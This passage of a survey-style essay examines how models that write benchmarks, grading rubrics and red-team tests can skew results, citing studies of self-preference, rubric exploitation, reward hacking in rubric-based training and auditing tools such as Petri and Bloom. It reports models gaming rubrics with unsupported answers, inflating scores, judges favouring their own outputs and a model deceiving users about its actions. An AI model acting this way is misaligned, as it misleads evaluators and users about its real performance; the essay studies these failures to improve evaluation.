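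When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, it rose from 11th place to 3rd, and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.979), and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The ranking from Claude's conversations used only 107 pairs, compared with 652 for the published ranking, so the exact places are uncertain. But each model ranked higher on the conversations it wrote, by enough to mislead anyone choosing between the two.

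This may be because the author still decides what a flaw looks like. An instruction to write an evasive answer can be interpreted in different ways, and a model may recognise its own idea of evasiveness more easily than another model's. If so, a fixed key is not enough to prevent self-bias when its categories are vague.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found smaller and less consistent effects. In its computer-science test, eight models wrote about 2,400 questions with answer keys, and a separate judge model helped remove questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on their own family's questions than on the rest. Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower on theirs, and Claude scored 9.1 points lower.

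Zheng and colleagues warn that a family may do badly on its own questions because those questions are harder for everyone. The published averages allow a rough correction. Models from other families scored about 4.5 points lower on Qwen's questions than on the rest, so Qwen did about 1.3 points better on its own questions than expected. Other families scored only about 2.4 points lower on Claude's questions, so Claude did almost 7 points worse on its own questions than expected. Every other family's corrected figure is within 1.5 points of zero. Removing doubtful answer keys may be one reason the advantages were so small, which would fit the *Silencer* results.

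*MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, includes a cross-check in which GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 each answered questions generated by itself and by the other two. Adjusted for model ability and question difficulty, scores were on average about 0.3 percentage points lower on a model's own questions, which is effectively no difference.

Other checks are too weak to rule out an advantage. In *UniCode* (2025), a programming test, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.6% of the problems it wrote and 56.6% of those written by o4-mini. It wrote only 104 problems, so its score on them has a standard error of almost 5 points. There was also a similar gap on problems curated by people, so DeepSeek-R1 may not have gained any advantage from writing its own.

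*RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models weigh conflicting social roles, relies on the fact that Gemini 2.5 Flash came first whether or not GPT-4.1 had written the scenarios. This shows that any advantage GPT-4.1 got from writing the scenarios was smaller than Gemini's lead, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Keeping only the hard questions

Models often write questions that are too easy. *SHELF* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gill and colleagues had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new questions met the original guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written ones. Many pipelines therefore select or rewrite questions for difficulty, which gives the models used for that step some of the setter's power.

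Selecting questions for difficulty can also select flawed ones. In BenchBench, between 3.5% and 14.1% of each author's questions failed the quality checks. Among authors with more failures, the remaining questions also tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones. Some of these authors' questions probably looked hard because they were unclear.

Tang and colleagues responded to this problem by removing the hardest 5% of their conversation pairs, after human checks and a separate training experiment suggested that many of them were mislabeled. *ActuBench* (2026) instead kept the 100 multiple-choice questions on actuarial science that models had found hardest. Four of the 50 models tested scored 98% on them. Few of the answer keys can therefore be wrong, unless the four models make the same mistakes as the keys, but the questions also no longer separate the best models.

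*P2NPCBench* takes selection for difficulty further by rewriting each problem until a panel of models fails. It tests whether models can distinguish between problems that look alike but differ greatly in difficulty. For instance, colouring a map so that neighbouring regions differ can be done efficiently with two colours, but no efficient method is known for three. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro disguised such problems as practical tasks. Four other models tried to solve them, and Gemini revised the wording for up to ten rounds, using what had made the panel fail before.

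An author in this position could win by making the problem impossible or changing its answer, so a rewritten problem must pass several checks. A program runs a trusted solution on every example and confirms that the limits on the inputs have not changed. A model outside the panel must solve the problem, and a model from a different developer rates its clarity and faithfulness to the original. No model may hold two of these roles.

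The checks worked well but missed some faulty problems. Three people compared 480 rewritten problems with the originals and found that 20 of the rewrites (4.2%) had changed the task or introduced an error. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20. If the other 1,650 or so problems have the same error rate, about 70 faulty ones remain.

The choice of panel may also have affected the ranking. The panel included models from DeepSeek and Qwen but none from Gemini, and newer DeepSeek and Qwen models took the final test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash each solved about 39% of the harder type of problem, compared with 63% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is from the same family as the model that wrote the benchmark. Gemini may be better at these problems, or the rewriting may have put DeepSeek and Qwen at a disadvantage, because it targeted weaknesses that their newer models may share with the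 older ones on the panel. Comparing how far each model's score fell between the original and rewritten problems would help separate these explanations.

Organisers can also use a filter to reduce the author's advantage. In *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand body movements in first-person video, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and later took the test. It had little freedom in writing them, because it filled in fixed templates, and rules derived the correct and incorrect options from existing annotations. Gemini and three other models then tried to answer the questions without seeing the video. *SOMA* removed a question if Gemini and at least one of the others answered it correctly. This removes questions that Gemini could guess from clues in its own phrasing, unless Gemini is the only model that recognises those clues.

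## Having agents write the grading rubric

Medical advice and business plans have no answer key, so evaluators often score them against a rubric. Whoever writes the rubric helps decide which answers count as good. Experts take a long time to write good rubrics, and many evaluators now have a language model write a separate one for each task.

### How a rubric produces a score

Most of these rubrics are lists of yes-or-no criteria, each worth some points. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program calculates

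score = points for the criteria the answer meets / total points available.

In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), the writer labels each criterion critical, major or minor, which makes it worth 5, 3 or 1 points. Some other rubrics also list faults that subtract points.

The writer chooses which criteria to include, how to word them, how many points each is worth and what to leave out. Suppose a user asks how much $120,000 will grow to in 30 years but doesn't mention an interest rate. Answer A explains that the result depends on the rate and asks for it. Answer B assumes 3% a year and gives a figure of about $291,000. Two people could agree on the criteria and still disagree about which one is critical:

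| | Answer A | Answer B | Points in a practical rubric | Points in a cautious rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an estimate | No | Yes | 5 | 3 |
| Asks for the missing interest rate | Yes | No | 3 | 5 |
| Is easy to understand | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| **Result** | | | A 44%, B 67% | A 67%, B 44% |

Both rubrics are defensible, since a rough figure may help one user and mislead another. Omitting or rewording a criterion can matter even more. If the writer of the practical rubric forgot about the interest rate, B would win by 100% to 17%. If the writer instead changed the first criterion to "gives an estimate or explains what is needed to make one", A would meet it too and win by 100% to 67%.

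The points assigned to each criterion may matter less, on average, than the choice of criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports no consistent improvement from any weighting method in a test that changed only how the points were combined, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. But individual verdicts can change in both directions while average accuracy stays the same, so points can still decide a close contest. Even a seemingly cosmetic choice of order in the rubric prompt can change the top-ranked answer, as it did on 15% to 41% of prompts in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026).

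### How model-written rubrics compare with human ones

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers from which people had already picked the better one. Experts then wrote two to ten criteria for each request, without seeing the answers. Each of seven judge models picked the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the experts' rubric. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the human choice. Random guessing would score 50%.

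| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges did 22 to 28 points better with human rubrics than with their own. Extra computation did not help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% no matter how many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric.

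The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so a judge without a rubric could do worse than chance. Still, the result shows that the judges could apply good criteria much better than they could write them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because experts can leave out a sensible criterion.

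The models often wrote rubrics without checking whether the request made sense. The savings example above is adapted from a real case in the benchmark. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate, while the model-written one checked the arithmetic and so favoured the answer that had made up a rate. Another user wanted Java code to translate every possible SQL database query into the query language used by MongoDB, another database. The human rubric required the answer to say that covering every case was unrealistic. The model-written one required particular software libraries and penalised the answer that stated its limits. Under model-written rubrics like these, an agent that always produces something would score higher than one that points out problems.

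Such errors affect a ranking of models less if they vary from task to task. *GenRubric* (2026) found that rubrics written by Qwen3.5-397B, a large general-purpose model, gave rankings of answers to individual requests that only loosely matched those from expert rubrics (a rank correlation of 0.29). But *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) averaged scores over 282 questions that patients and carers had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline, and found that rubrics written by GPT-5 put 22 models in mostly the same order as rubrics written by cancer specialists in training.

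GPT-5's rubrics raised the scores by 17.9 points on average, so anyone who used them to decide whether a model was good enough for patients would have been too optimistic. The stable order is only partly reassuring, because the models' scores under the specialists' rubrics ranged from 46.5% to 82.3%, and even large errors can leave such widely spread scores in the same order, though the top three models, o3, Grok-4 and GPT-5, were within four points of each other. The specialists had also seen sample answers from four models, and AI had polished and merged their drafts, which may have made the two sets of rubrics more alike.

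### Asking for several points of view

One remedy is to draw criteria from more than one source. *RubricHub* (2026) says that rubrics from a single model have a "perspective bias", and it pools criteria from several models. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prompt a single model to write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist.

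In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from a single viewpoint gave the most points for covering them all. The five roles added criteria for admitting that this was impractical and choosing a narrower scope. When GPT-OSS-120B both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, using the roles raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 74.5% on RewardBench-2, a test of whether judges prefer the better answer.

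Fu and colleagues remove a criterion only if it repeats another word for word. They keep similar criteria because agreement between roles may show that something is important. But all five roles come from the same model, so the agreement may only reflect that model's tendencies. Each near-copy also adds weight, as a duplicated task does in a benchmark. Anything the model overlooks in every role will still be missing from the rubric.

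### Exploiting what the rubric leaves out

A gap in a rubric matters most when an answerer looks for it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks whose honest answer is that the evidence does not support a conclusion. Each task has a fixed set of documents and a certificate listing what an honest answer may and may not claim. One model writes a rubric without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes the answer it expects to score highest, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 then uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if Opus 5's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a separate check, also by Opus 5, finds that its answer violated the certificate.

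One task asked for the probability, as a single percentage, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such figure. Claude Sonnet nevertheless wrote a rubric that offered full points on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence showed that the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, which explained that nobody could estimate the probability from the documents, scored 36.

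Across 150 tasks, the share of rubrics the attacker exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4 mini. On 45 especially hard tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. The attacker exploited none of the 45 rubrics that Qin and colleagues derived from the certificates, but this is not an independent test because the same certificates determined what counted as a violation.

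A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks. Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed at least that often. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show an attacker exactly which unsupported claim to make. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

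These rates depend heavily on which model checks for violations. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, using the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the exploitation rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing rubric writers is therefore more useful than relying on any single percentage.

The risk was much lower when the answerer had not seen the rubric. In a small test on 18 of the hard tasks, Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each, and Haiku picked the best using a rubric written by Opus. On the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, Haiku never chose a dishonest one. But an agent that competes under its own rubric knows what is in it. Answering in a new session removes much of that knowledge, because the same model can write quite different rubrics for the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45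 hard tasks, and on 27 tasks the attacker succeeded against some of the rubrics and failed against others.

### What happens when models train on rubric scores

Reinforcement learning lets a model find gaps in a rubric without reading it. The model answers many prompts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way on medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger models check the results.

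Some of the apparent improvement came from mistakes by the judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for medical questions, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly won credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of all the mistaken credits went to answers that contained only one of the two things a criterion required. A rubric writer can make this error less likely by splitting such criteria in two.

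A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the three stronger models compared answers from before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts if they used the rubrics, but the original model's on 78.4% if they did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

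Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the criteria. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and fewer than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but hard to list every way it could be wrong or tedious. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. This pattern doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Testing that would require retraining the model with different rubrics.

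The rubrics came from RubricHub, which pools criteria from several models, and they were still imbalanced. Rubrics written by people have the same imbalance, though it is weaker. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, 76% of the points reward including something. In a peer assessment, rubrics like these would favour agents that write long, thorough answers, no matter who wrote the rubrics.

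In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find gaps in the rubric before training starts. For example, a rubric's only criterion might be that the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does so but places Paris in Asia would get full marks. In their RubricArmor method, one agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the fault is serious. A third agent then revises the rubric until the answer loses points. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

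RubricArmor raised the average accuracy of rubrics by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 70.1% to 77.1% on nine sets of paired answers. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests), so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. When the attacker only described possible faults and did not write an answer, accuracy reached 71.7%, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric in the abstract achieves little. The method can still miss faults that the model confirming the attacks does not recognise.

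### Rewarding a model for meeting its own criteria

An agent that writes a rubric for its own work can raise its score by making the criteria easy to meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write criteria for each request and then answer it. Half of the reward depended on whether the answer met the model's own criteria, which created an incentive to write easy ones. Another 30% depended on whether the answer met an existing reference rubric, and 20% on the format.

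Yu and colleagues expected the model to write a few trivial criteria, so they tied the format reward to the number of criteria. The reward was highest for ten and fell to zero at five or fifteen. When they removed this rule and retrained the model, the average number of criteria on a set of open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of expert criteria that its answers met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%.

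This is only partial evidence of gaming. The shorter rubrics often merged several requirements into one broad criterion, which is not necessarily easier to meet. Shorter rubrics also take less effort to write. The reference rubric still discouraged bad answers. Counting criteria cannot prevent gaming by itself, since a model could write ten trivial ones.

In a comparison more relevant to peer assessment, Yu and colleagues trained one version of the model without the reference rubric, so its reward depended only on its own criteria and the format. A separate judge using this version's rubrics chose the better answer 68.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% using rubrics from before this training and 74.6% using rubrics from a version trained only on the reference rubric.

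Yet the version trained on its own criteria followed instructions slightly better than the one trained on the reference rubric, averaging 57.2% against 56.8% on three tests. It had learned to write criteria that helped with its own answers but were less useful for judging other models, so an organiser can't assume that criteria a model writes for its own use would be a fair rubric for others.

### When the judge is also an answerer

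The judge can favour itself even if someone else wrote the rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests. For each of twelve judges, they calculated

self-preference ratio = share of failures the judge passes in its own answers / share of failures it passes in unrelated models' answers.

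A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. Six of the twelve judges had ratios above 1.5 on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but the highest was 1.47 and only two were statistically significant.

The most extreme ratio, 20 for GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, is partly due to GPT-5's accuracy as a judge. It got 97% of its verdicts right and seldom passed other models' failures, so the ratio's denominator is small. The ratios also do not show that a judge recognises and favours its own work, since it may just repeat the mistake it made when it wrote the code.

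On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of a panel of five judges. Self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than the panel did. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, excused its own failures less often than those of unrelated models. The panel included Maverick and a model from each of the other families, which tends to hide some self-preference.

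Whoever writes the rubric can affect how much the judge's bias can change the scores. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that listed faults, and on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, than on criteria about accuracy. Listing more faults in the rubric would correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but it would also make an independent judge more important. A panel of judges reduced the bias on IFEval but did not eliminate it.

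In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, and judging without a rubric did not reduce it.

A different experiment on IFEval detected no self-preference. Models from four families wrote drafts that broke an instruction, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem. Models rejected good edits to their own drafts 5.1 percentage points less often than models seeing the same drafts for the first time, a difference that could easily be chance. With 85 comparisons, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 points.

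This result conflicts less with Pombal and colleagues' result than it seems to, since most of their IFEval ratios were not significant either. The two experiments also tested different things. A model may overlook a fault in its own work but accept a correction once someone points it out. The revision experiment therefore offers some reassurance about letting agents respond to criticism, but not about letting them score themselves.

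### Does the writer of a rubric favour its own answers?

There are good reasons to suspect that a rubric written by an agent might favour that agent's own answers. In Fu and colleagues' method, as in several others, the model writes a sample answer first and then writes the criteria with that answer in view. The criteria could easily describe features of the sample that a rival's equally good answer lacks. Organisers still have a strong reason to use sample answers. In Fu and colleagues' tests with GPT-OSS-120B, adding them to the prompt for a single-viewpoint rubric raised accuracy on RewardBench-2 from 52.3% to 64.4%.

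Rubricon favours particular models by design. It collects answers from a model the organisers consider strong and one they consider weak, then chooses the draft rubric that gives the strong model the largest lead. Later, it removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one. This works well if the organisers are right about the two models, and Tkachenko and colleagues report 9% closer agreement with expert rubrics than the best competing method. But using such a rubric to compare the same two models would be circular, and it could also disadvantage a rival whose style differs from the strong model's.

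No published study appears to have tested the writer's advantage directly. The nearest evidence comes from *ImpossibleRubrics*, in which Qin and colleagues had Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each attack the same 45 rubrics, all written by Opus 5. Opus 5 succeeded on 16 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 15, so Opus 5 was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting rubrics it had written itself. But both attackers had read the rubrics and were trying to cheat, so the test cannot show whether Opus 5's criteria favour its ordinary answers. Opus 5 also checked both sets of attacks for violations.

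Other studies make only part of the comparison. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and varied which model wrote the rubrics. The judge agreed with human preferences 77.5% of the time using rubrics from the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% using GPT-5's and 79.2% using Gemini's own. Gemini may write better rubrics, or it may understand its own more easily. Either way, the results don't show whether Gemini's rubrics favour its own answers.

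In PanCanBench, GPT-5 was a contestant and the judge under both sets of rubrics, so its leniency toward itself should have affected both sets of scores. If GPT-5 gained more than the average 17.9 points when its own rubrics replaced the specialists', that would suggest that writing the rubrics gave it an advantage. But the extra gain could also come from GPT-5 judging itself more generously on criteria it had written.

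A proper test would have one independent judge grade every model's answers with every model's rubrics. For example, six models could each write a rubric for each of 200 tasks without seeing any answers, then answer the tasks in new sessions without seeing any rubrics. A judge from an unrelated model family would check each answer against all six rubrics for its task, without knowing which model wrote either. With ten criteria per rubric, that requires 72,000 verdicts.

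Suppose two of the models received these average scores:

| Rubric writer | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 64 |
| B | 66 | 68 |

Model A leads model B by 6 points under A's rubrics and trails by 2 under B's. Any difference in ability affects both comparisons equally, so the 8-point change is the sum of the advantages the two models get from writing the rubrics, an average of 4 points each. With all six models, a regression could estimate each model's advantage separately, and resampling whole tasks could provide the margins of error.

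Human-written rubrics for the same tasks would help to interpret the result. If A also led by about 6 points under those rubrics, its own would look fair and B's would look biased towards B. The organisers could then repeat the experiment, with each model drafting an answer before writing its rubric. If each model's advantage under its own rubrics grew, the organisers would have to weigh that bias against the accuracy gained from sample answers, or show the rubric writer samples from models outside the contest.

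## Red-teaming and self-play training, where one model picks the tests for another

Red-teaming means looking for harmful or unwanted behaviour in a system, usually before its release. A language model that red-teams another is a setter, because it chooses where to look for failures and writes the test cases. A judge, sometimes the same model, then decides which replies count as failures. The setter and its target rarely compete in a ranking, but developers use the results to compare models, so the setter's choices can still affect which model looks safest.

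### From Gopher to Petri

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, a chatbot answer them, and a classifier (a program trained to recognise offensive text) flag offensive replies. The chatbot was based on Gopher, a large DeepMind model that also wrote the questions. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, so one model family filled all three roles.

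When prompted only for a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher wrote 500,000, and the classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive. Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward Gopher for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot was the same in both tests, and the rate rose because the questions went from a broad range of small talk to mostly a single kind of question. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, a 2023 study of repeated red-teaming, found a similar tendency to move to topics where failures were easier to find.

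Laboratories now let the testing model hold a whole conversation with its target. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, people write "seed instructions" that describe a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates any software tools, and adapts to the target's replies, and a judge model scores the transcript. People therefore choose the broad topics, and the auditor decides how to pursue them.

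Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. This doesn't prove bias, but Anthropic had built the test. It also acknowledged that precise comparisons were harder because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three judges from different developers. Each auditor tested each target on 181 seeds, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best and were about equal. Using three judges limits the effect of any one judge's self-preference. However, the reported scores are averages over both auditors, so readers cannot tell from them whether the Claude auditor finds fewer failures in Claude models. An evaluator could check by comparing the gap between Claude and GPT targets under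 one auditor with the gap under the other. As with any two setters, this would give only the average of the two auditors' home advantages, not each one's separately.

The choice of seeds also affects the results. Anthropic calls the frequency of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour "largely arbitrary", and so treats the scores as meaningful only relative to one another. But an overall ranking would also depend on the mix of seeds. GPT models seldom took drastic actions that nobody had requested, while Grok 4 often deceived users about what it had done, so a set with more seeds about deception would put Grok further behind. Editing the seeds for realism also led several models to take fewer unrequested actions, probably because they overlooked opportunities that were now less obvious.

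Petri has been part of the safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Other labs can now use a tool that a competitor doesn't control, but someone still has to choose the seeds and the auditor.

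### What changes when the tester changes

Bloom, another Anthropic tool, measures one behaviour in depth. The user describes the behaviour, and models interpret the description, write scenarios, act them out with the target model, and score it from 1 to 10. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) swapped the models at several of these stages.

Four models wrote scenarios for a test of political bias, all from the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly had users ask for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 tended to use questions about policy. Grok's questions leaned toward the Democrats more than any other model's, Kimi's were more often conservative, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. A target that is even-handed about policy but not when asked for its opinion would therefore look less biased in GPT-5's scenarios than in Claude's or Grok's.

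Gupta and colleagues also kept the scenarios fixed and changed only the model that acted them out. One target had secret instructions to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. Three testers found a gap of about 6 points between this target and the ordinary version of the same model, but GPT-5 found only 1 point. Someone who relied on GPT-5 would have concluded that the instructions had little effect. The team's impression was that GPT-5 excelled at simulating technical environments such as coding, so it was not a worse tester in general.

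Changing the tester can also change how the targets rank. When Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, the order depended on how much reasoning the tester did. Agreement between the rankings was 0.38 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version of the test, but the other three changed places. Changing the length of the conversations (agreement of 0.63) or the number of examples (0.66) affected the order less.

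In Bloom's published comparison of 16 models, several of which were Claude models, Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, acted them out and judged the results. It agreed with human scores on 40 transcripts better than the other judges did (a correlation of 0.86), partly because the team had refined the judging prompts using Claude's mistakes. This supports its use as a judge, but with only one tester, nobody can calculate any advantage the Claude models gained from being tested by another Claude model.

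The tester's general ability also matters. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied more than 600 pairs of testers and targets in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They found that stronger testers uncovered more failures, and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the tester. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that the tester was too weak.

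### What counts as a failure

Two evaluators can use the same tester and still disagree if they count failures differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one red-teaming method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The higher figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the lower one from checking a single reply. A model with a 1% chance of failing on each attempt has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392.

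The number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always fails on one request in five and never fails on the others, while model B has a 5% chance of failing on any request:

| Requests on which the model fails at least once | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per request | 20% | 5% |
| Fifty attempts per request | 20% | 92% |

An organisation worried about accidental harm to ordinary users might prefer B. One worried about persistent attackers might prefer A.

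Errors by the judge can also create a difference where none exists. On average,

measured failure rate = h × t + m × (1 − t),

where t is the true failure rate, h is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and m is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. Yet one system's measured rate is 46% and the other's is 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable replies, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Evaluators therefore need to check both kinds of error separately for each target.

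Some tests count helpful answers as failures. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of its ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would look unsafe mainly because of how the test setter defined harm. Red-teaming can still find examples of genuine failures, even when the failure rates are not comparable.

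### Letting a model explore its own abilities

A tester can also look for what a model does well. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a "scientist" model to propose tasks for a "subject", which can be the same model. The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program, with instructions and a scoring method. It checks how easily the subject solves the task, adjusts the difficulty, and discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones. A program scores the tasks that have a single correct answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest.

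When GPT-4o tested itself 5,000 times, it kept 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, from arithmetic to legal interpretation. In one task, it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", but it left out the replacement. New kinds of task were still appearing at the end of the run, so the list of its abilities was incomplete.

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results, and these reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic verdicts matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of approved answers that were right with the share of right answers that were approved. The automatic scoring was slightly too generous, which could be self-preference, since GPT-4o was judging its own answers, or general leniency. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult.

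With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the same number of attempts produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups. Many were more unusual, such as designing a language for an underwater species that navigates by echoes. The assessment of GPT-4o's abilities therefore depended heavily on which model created the tasks. This supports Lu and colleagues' suggestion to use several scientists, though the larger number of tasks doesn't mean Sonnet is the better tester, because open-ended tasks like these are hard to score.

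Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, also attempted GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks and did worse in almost every area. Some of that gap may be because the scientist had adjusted the difficulty to suit GPT-4o. When GPT-4o instead wrote tasks with Llama as the subject, it found failures that the first set had not targeted, including one on rotating a three-by-three grid.

### Setting questions for training

In self-play training, the setter, called the proposer, writes practice tasks instead of a test. A solver attempts them, and training rewards both. The proposer and solver can be copies of one model or the same model in two roles.

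Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on programming tasks this way. In one type of task, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. Running the program supplies the answer key. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver never or always solves therefore earns nothing. One that it solves half the time earns 0.5, and one that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. The formula favours the hardest task that the solver can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards moderate difficulty most.

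*R-Zero* (2025) applies the idea to mathematics questions without any outside source of answers. The solver's most common answer becomes the key. If p is the share of its answers that match this key, the proposer's basic reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

with a deduction for repeating questions.

| Share of attempts that match the key | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
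| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In R-Zero, the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer can never be 0, because the most common answer always matches itself. More importantly, the share measures agreement, not correctness. The proposer earns the full reward when the solver is split evenly between two wrong answers, or when it reads an ambiguous question in two ways.

### How the questions deteriorate

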